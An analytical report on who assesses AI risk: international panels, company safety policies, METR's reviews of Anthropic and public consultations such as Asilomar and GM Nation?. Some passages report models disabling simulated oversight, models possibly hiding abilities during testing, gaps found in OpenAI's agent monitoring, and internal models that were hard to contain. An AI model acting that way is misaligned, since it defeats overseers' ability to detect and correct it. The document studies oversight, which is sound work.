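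In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer. It obliged them to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures, but did not require specific cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers proposed several explanations, including natural changes in air currents and solar activity. In September 1987, before an expedition had produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. The negotiators based these cuts on the expected damage to ozone worldwide and deliberately set aside the still unexplained Antarctic hole.

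Several things made this acceptable. The 1985 agreement cost little and gave governments a forum for negotiating when the evidence improved. In 1986 about 150 scientists from several countries published a joint assessment of the ozone layer, which made it harder for each delegation to rely on its own national study. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had found cheap alternatives. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986 after years of opposing them. American producers feared that without such limits they would face national rules that did not bind their European competitors.

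The Montreal Protocol made its cuts to CFCs easier to accept and to change. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The protocol also required expert panels to review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. In 1990, with much stronger evidence, the parties agreed to stop using the main CFCs by 2000, and later brought the date forward.

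AI also has few leading developers, and a framework that commits governments to research and regular review would cost little. But a refrigerator maker could replace CFCs with another coolant and keep selling refrigerators. A company told to stop building more capable AI has no comparable substitute to sell, so its resistance would probably last longer than DuPont's.

### The Energy Department's five authors

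In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, commissioned a climate assessment through a very different process from the IPCC's. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that Wright picked five scientists shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 working on the next National Climate Assessment. All five were known for doubting mainstream views on climate change. Their Climate Working Group gave its report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The Energy Department published the report in July before inviting comments.

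The group argued that warming appeared to do less economic damage than people commonly believed, and that aggressive measures against it could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to repeal its *endangerment finding*, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions.

More than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered with a review of over 400 pages, which concluded that the report was biased and full of errors. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the evidence for the 2009 conclusion had grown stronger. The group of five included no one who held the majority view, and the EPA had their conclusions before outside scientists could respond. Wright's defenders could reply that an official panel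 tends to choose people who agree with it, and that a few critics may see what hundreds of colleagues have missed. That is a good reason to commission a minority report, but it does not address either problem with how this one was produced.

Two advocacy groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires committees advising the government to have balanced membership, open meetings and public records. On September 17, 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the group was an advisory committee subject to the law but denied a preliminary injunction, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The department had already dissolved the group.

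On January 30, 2026, in the latest ruling in the case, Young confirmed that the group had been a federal advisory committee and declared that the government had violated the law. The remedy was limited, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The judge found that the government had made up for the secrecy by releasing records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it. He did not rule on the climate science or order the department to withdraw the report.

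The EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later. The final rule rested mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorize the agency to limit vehicle emissions to address global climate change. The agency may have avoided the scientific argument because the report had become a liability, though it might have preferred the legal one anyway. Health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. The administration got the policy it wanted without persuading many scientists, which suggests that discrediting an assessment does little to stop a government that can find other grounds.

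### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Seventy-five experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100. Yoshua Bengio chaired all three. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

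More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition. These advisers comment on the draft, but the writers have full discretion over the text. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also review it. The writers promise to consider these comments but, unlike the IPCC's authors, do not promise to publish a reply to each one.

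The contributors hold a wide range of views. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, although Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies based on extinction forecasts. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, was also an adviser. Their participation makes this panel much harder to dismiss as one side's work than the Energy Department's group, though it doesn't mean they endorse every sentence.

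On loss of control, the 2026 edition states that some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. It reports the evidence on three conditions for loss of control rather than averaging these views into a probability. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, must tend to use that ability harmfully, and must operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, for example, but the report concludes that no current system could cause a loss of control.

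This is more useful to an official who wants to know what to watch for than to one who needs a value for *p*, although a single number would have hidden the disagreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that AI researchers adopt the IPCC's graded terms, but acknowledges that experts disagree most about extreme risks. They might be able to agree only on "low confidence" for those risks.

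The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the new UN panel would cover broader concerns. The narrower scope allowed for more depth, but people who think extinction already gets too much attention may see it as taking sides.

The American government had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2025 but not in 2026. Bengio said that the government gave feedback on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The government did not say whether it objected to the contents. The writers could publish without its consent, which would have been harder with an IPCC summary. But the other governments had also only nominated advisers, which committed them to much less than approving individual sentences would have.

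AI progress makes these reports age quickly. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note telling readers to take the results into account. The team published two further updates before the second edition.

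### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a permanent panel of 40 experts who serve for three years. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy. It also may not deal with military AI, which is part of the danger that some experts fear most.

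The secretary-general proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and, according to the Inquirer, also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen it. Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

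The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The panel's members call the report a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. They also describe their agreement as "not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this wording plays down disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They have a point, because the executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't mention that some experts find the most extreme outcomes implausible. The panel is more open about uncertainty on other subjects, listing several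 on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological weapons and whether existing rules for AI work.

Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish its members' interests and how much its donors gave, though they stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry. Dignum belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

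They are less sure whether governments can filter the panel's text. The resolution does not provide for line-by-line approval, and the panel says it had full discretion. Governments can still apply pressure, since they appoint the members and may decide whether the panel continues during a review in the Assembly's next session.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the panel when he presented its report. He told governments "Do not wait" and said "The science is here" (United Nations, 2026). He was entitled to draw a political conclusion, but someone who heard only the speech might not realize that the scientists had made no recommendation and had listed major gaps in the evidence.

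Bengio is also a co-chair of the UN panel, and several other members had contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report to support its claim that governments depend largely on the test data developers choose to share. Agreement between the two panels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
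|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint members |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through advisers | No approval |
| Reviewers' comments | Published with replies | Considered by the writers | Wider consultation planned after the first report |
| Disagreement | Graded confidence, with an annex if needed | Opposing views described in the text | Broad consensus, with a list of gaps |
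| Timing | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with shorter briefs |

### Evidence that only companies hold

A rival climate scientist can download temperature records and satellite data and check the IPCC's conclusions, but much of the comparable evidence about AI belongs to the developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose and how it did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Companies also have models more capable than the ones the public can use. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers can't simply repeat the work.

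A panel may follow excellent procedures and still reach the wrong conclusion because a company withheld a result. More careful review by outsiders wouldn't help, since they haven't seen the result either. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, and their employees could have noticed errors that nobody else could. They would also have known what the draft left out, but they had no duty to say so.

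Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN panel for relying on evidence from developers or people close to them after warning about companies' self-assessments. The criticism is partly unfair. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that tested the models itself. But METR can test only the models it has access to. If the estimate is right, a task length published in an annual report could also be too low by a factor of three to eight by the time the next edition appears.

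Participants in a 2026 workshop considered what an IPCC for AI risk would need. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that they liked the idea of several independent teams building risk models and a central body comparing them. Because they expected commercial and geopolitical incentives to affect how developers presented the risks of their own systems, they suggested that companies report incidents to a trusted organization outside both government and industry. They based this suggestion on an American system in which pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, which could penalize them.

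A body that collects incident reports could give panels evidence they now lack, particularly about failures that companies would rather not publicize. It would work less well for dangers that have not yet produced an incident. Pilots can report a near miss because they notice it, but a developer may not know that its model hid a dangerous ability during testing.

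## When an AI company judges the danger of its own models

An AI company typically runs the safety tests on each of its new models, interprets the results and decides whether the model is too dangerous to use or sell, usually before a scientific panel knows about it. The company earns money if it decides that the model is safe enough. A pesticide maker also runs many of the safety tests on its own product, but a regulator reads the results and decides whether the product may go on sale.

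The company's staff should be involved because they know the model best and can act within days. But a reassuring verdict from the company is weak evidence, like a manufacturer's finding that its own weed killer is safe. An alarming verdict deserves more weight, since it usually goes against the company's interests.

### From a threshold to an outside review

Most leading developers have a written safety policy. The critical article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* explains the basic idea. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and promises not to release a model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. A decision under such a policy has roughly six steps:

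1. *Threshold.* The company describes in advance an ability that would call for more protection.
2. *Tests.* Its staff, sometimes with outside specialists, look for that ability in a new model.
3. *Judgment.* Its managers decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or whether the tests leave the question open.
4. *Safeguards.* The company adds protections, delays the release or carries on as before.
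5. *Report.* It publishes its reasoning, minus whatever it considers sensitive.
6. *Outside review.* Somebody from another organization checks the reasoning, on terms the company has agreed to.

The company controls the first five steps and strongly influences the sixth. It can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, since the people who wrote the first thresholds had to guess what future models would be like. But to check whether a company kept its promise, an outsider has to find out which version applied at the time.

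### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The company's policy sorts protections into numbered levels. At level 2, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards against opportunistic theft of a model's weights. Level 3 is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government.

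The policy requires the higher level if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed level 3. It applied level 3 anyway, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under level 2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing earlier because it expected one of its next models might cross the threshold.

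This rule is closer to the Wingspread statement than to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, because it requires the company to act when in doubt, while Principle 15 only rules out doubt as an excuse for delay. The safeguards also placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic, which could still sell the model and could relax them later if further tests were reassuring.

An outsider could read the policy and confirm that it required the response Anthropic announced, given the doubt the company expressed. Anyone with an account could also try to get weapons advice out of Opus 4 and see whether it refused. But outsiders could not inspect the defenses against theft or repeat the company's own tests under the same conditions. The phrase "sufficiently far" also has no numerical definition. A less careful company with the same results might have declared its model far enough below the threshold and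 kept the weaker protections, and no outsider could have shown that it was wrong.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of people who used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

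Anthropic's August report covered models that existed on July 15, including one the company had not released. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

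They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. If training had reliably made the models honest, that might be some reason to trust the next model trained the same way. But a model's limited ability is no reason to trust a more capable successor, so the reassurance lasts only until the company builds one.

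Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

### The threshold of November 2026

How soon a more capable model arrives depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold that applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems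 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

The public sentence was therefore probably true, but an outsider would hardly have guessed from it how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

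METR published that review on November 5 together with a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

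Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold, so METR's central figures do not put Anthropic clearly on either side of the factor of two it had mentioned in August.

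METR also heard from employees who said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason not to let a company measure the speedup by asking its staff. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days but still wait weeks for a training run.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of this uncertainty. It reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not give the range or mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

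On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense for an early-warning threshold, because a company that waits to observe the acceleration may have little time to respond. The wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its July models might have crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than METR's review, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

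Outsiders could verify less in this case than in May 2025. They could read the filing, and a company that misleads investors in one risks being sued, but a company's expectation is hard to prove false. Outsiders could not check the forecasts either, because METR saw them but could not publish them. Even the past acceleration is hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

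### Resident evaluators and embedded assessors

Anthropic has since given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced employee-like access for a METR team, which it likened to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and announced agreements with four outside groups.

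| | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

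Anthropic's arrangement probably lets one group see more, while OpenAI's lets outsiders compare several groups' findings. Anthropic has other evaluators too, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. Because METR works at both companies, a favorable report on each would not be two independent opinions.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models to analyze data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

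In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

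Gyges wrote this in September, before METR disputed both the evidence for Anthropic's low rating and its position on the threshold. Those reviews are good evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic in public, but they don't give METR the authority of a bank examiner. An examiner works for a government that can penalize the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds, and a company can decline to show it something. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside knows whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

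The same limits apply after an evaluator finds a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What redaction protects and what it hides

METR's November assessment began before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table describing the redactions.

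Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, especially for the people who fear AI most. If METR had published a method that doubles the speed of AI research to prove that Anthropic was moving dangerously fast, every rival could have used it. Some details might also help criminals or hostile governments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for these reasons and because the details were commercially sensitive.

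The same redaction protects both the public and the company's lead over its competitors, so an outsider cannot tell which was the reason for it. Readers also cannot safely take the missing evidence on trust. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous about the speed-up. Another expert might have disagreed with the majority, but no other expert outside the company can see the data. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

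Companies do not always redact this much. In a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the text. But that study was about whether agents might escape control, and a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to involve more trade secrets.

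An AI company can keep details from competitors and still let a government read METR's full assessment, just as European regulators read manufacturers' unpublished studies of glyphosate. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second group of evaluators with the same access could also check METR's reading of the data. With either check, the public would still have to take someone's word, but would no longer rely on a single organization whose access depends on the company it is judging.

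### Models that employees do not want to release

The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

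"Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and outsiders cannot examine the tests. But the report fits with Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' support for him in September. Employees who own shares also have little to gain from saying that their company cannot sell its best product. The report does not contradict METR's agreement that the risk was low, because METR was judging the models of July 15. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, the four months since then produced about as much progress as eight months at the old rate.

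Anthropic's reply is also correct, but incomplete. A model can attack other computer systems or help build its successor without being released. Withholding a model would protect people from customers who might misuse it. But users and independent researchers find many of the faults in released models, and they cannot test one that stays inside the company. For its November assessment, METR did not test the unreleased models itself and relied on the company's records and interviews with company staff.

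## Who takes part in deciding

If a dangerous model stays inside an AI company, the company's managers and perhaps a few outside evaluators decide whether everyone else runs the risk. Most of the people in danger never learn about the decision. The managers and evaluators may well estimate the danger better than anyone else, but that doesn't give them the right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

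### Expertise and authority

Knowing the size of a risk does not give experts the authority to decide whether others should take it. The philosopher David Estlund sums up this problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon who knows that 2% of patients die from an operation to relieve pain cannot order anyone to have it, because the death rate does not show whether the relief is worth the risk. Likewise, a degree in machine learning does not help anyone decide whether faster medical progress is worth a 1% chance of extinction. Each patient can make their own choice about surgery, but people who face a risk from a technology all have to live with the same decision.

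Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, gave the opposing argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought public fear led American regulators to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. In 1987, senior staff of the Environmental Protection Agency had ranked environmental problems by risk and found that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than their own ranking. The agency gave hazardous waste sites much more attention than indoor radon, for example. Breyer wanted a small group of scientifically trained civil servants, protected from political pressure, to move money to where it would save more lives.

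Breyer's argument is strong when experts roughly agree on how many people each hazard kills. When they disagree as widely as they do about AI, his civil servants would have to side with one group of experts, and their training would not give them the right to make that choice for everyone else.

If experts estimate the risk and the public decides whether to accept it, experts still make some of the value judgments, as the pathologists did when they classified doubtful growths in rats. Whoever decides which questions are technical therefore has a lot of power.

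### Asilomar and Cambridge

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy.

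The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide what to do next. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists and people from companies and government agencies. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the lawyers there warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists were not careful.

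The Asilomar organizers limited the discussion to laboratory safety. They excluded biological weapons on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent three scientists to the meeting, but was planning secret weapons work with the techniques under discussion. The organizers also left out ethics. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* explains that defining the problem as technical helped justify letting scientists govern themselves, since only they could solve it. Some participants had wanted public input and an explicit ban on weapons work.

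The scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules that let most of the research resume, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued federal guidelines in 1976. Many of the original leaders met again 25 years later and concluded that the conference had succeeded only because its organizers had limited the questions to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). That is plausible, because 150 people could hardly have agreed on the ethics of altering human genes in a few days. But the leaders were judging success by whether the participants agreed, which they did partly by setting aside the real danger of biological weapons, though discussing weapons probably wouldn't have stopped a secret Soviet program.

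In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents could ask whether the research should happen in their city at all. Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. In the summer of 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, where he told scientists from Harvard and MIT to speak plain English. The city council asked for a pause and appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business.

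The board heard scientists on both sides over several months and staged a mock trial. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city biohazards committee. The council made these recommendations law the next month.

Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, argue that Cambridge's rules helped make it a center of biotechnology, because the company Biogen chose the city for its clear and consistent regulation. Being near Harvard and MIT is an obvious alternative explanation, and one of Biogen's founders was a Harvard professor, but the rules at least didn't drive the industry away.

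The Cambridge board is good evidence that laypeople can deal with a technical dispute if they have months to study it and a specific decision to make. It is weaker evidence that laypeople can correct experts' mistakes, because the board mostly accepted safety rules that scientists had written.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a public debate about whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people returned the questionnaire, and more than half of them said the crops should never be grown in Britain.

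People who give up an evening to discuss modified crops are likely to have strong opinions about them, so the organizers also recruited 77 people from the general population, who met twice, two weeks apart. This group came to see more possible benefits, for instance in medicine, but also became more worried about the risks. In a separate representative survey by Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues, more than a third of people opposed modified food, but about as many neither supported nor opposed it. The questionnaires therefore made the public seem more decided than it was, but they correctly showed that few people were eager for the crops.

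Participants could raise almost any objection, including distrust of seed companies, which a World Trade Organization panel later left out of its ruling on the crops. But the debate ended days before the government's science review appeared and about three months before the results of large farm trials. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and approved one variety of maize in principle, with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Most participants got the result they wanted only because Bayer withdrew the maize.

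### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and estimates of how long it would take range from 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium either. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended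 that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but that work on mirror molecules for medicines continue.

Most of the nearly 40 authors said they had started out as skeptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Because they were arguing against their own earlier plans, their warning is more credible than one from people who had always opposed the research. But much of the argument is still untested. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, while the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Laboratories could safely study the immune response without making a mirror organism.

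Ting Zhu's laboratory in China is trying to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu (2025) accepts a ban on creating dangerous organisms but considers restrictions on basic research premature. The group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell needs hundreds or thousands of components. Zhu would wait to decide on further rules until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts. This would preserve useful research, but it requires governments to agree on rules before anyone gets from an ordinary cell to a mirror one. Zhu also has a professional interest in continuing the research. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biologist Andrew Ellington compares the warning to banning the transistor because of cybercrime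 30 years later.

Adamala and colleagues invited the public to join the discussion, but specialists have dominated the meetings so far. In October 2025, the organizers of a workshop with more than 125 participants in Washington and online asked them whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage. Only 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure, although 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. Gillum and colleagues nevertheless report a consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. The poll does not show a consensus, though participants may have changed their minds during the day or favored restraint without a legal ban.

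Several American funders have refused to support work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium by February 2026 and that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organization RAND, still described the policy discussion as emerging.

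Even without a ban, scientists have so far held back from creating mirror life, partly because they can still make mirror molecules and so give up very little.

| | Who took part | What they could question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 150 people, mostly American scientists | Laboratory safety, but not weapons or ethics | Federal guidelines |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | A small board of residents, advised by scientists | Whether and how to allow the research in the city | Permission with conditions |
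| *GM Nation?*, 2003 | Anyone who came, plus 77 recruited people | Almost anything about the crops | Approval of one crop, which its owner withdrew |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Mostly specialists | Whether to create the organisms and which steps toward them to allow | Funders' refusals and voluntary restraint |

*GM Nation?* was by far the most open of the four, but its participants had much less visible influence than the handful of people on the Cambridge board.

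### When a fair procedure helps

People may accept a decision they dislike if they had a say in it. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a work goal. Some could comment before the experimenter settled on it, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who spoke beforehand considered the procedure fairest. But even those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change anything, considered it fairer than those who had no say did.

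That result casts doubt on judging a consultation by how satisfied people are with it. An official who has already made up her mind might gain accepted legitimacy by listening politely, without doing anything to justify the decision.

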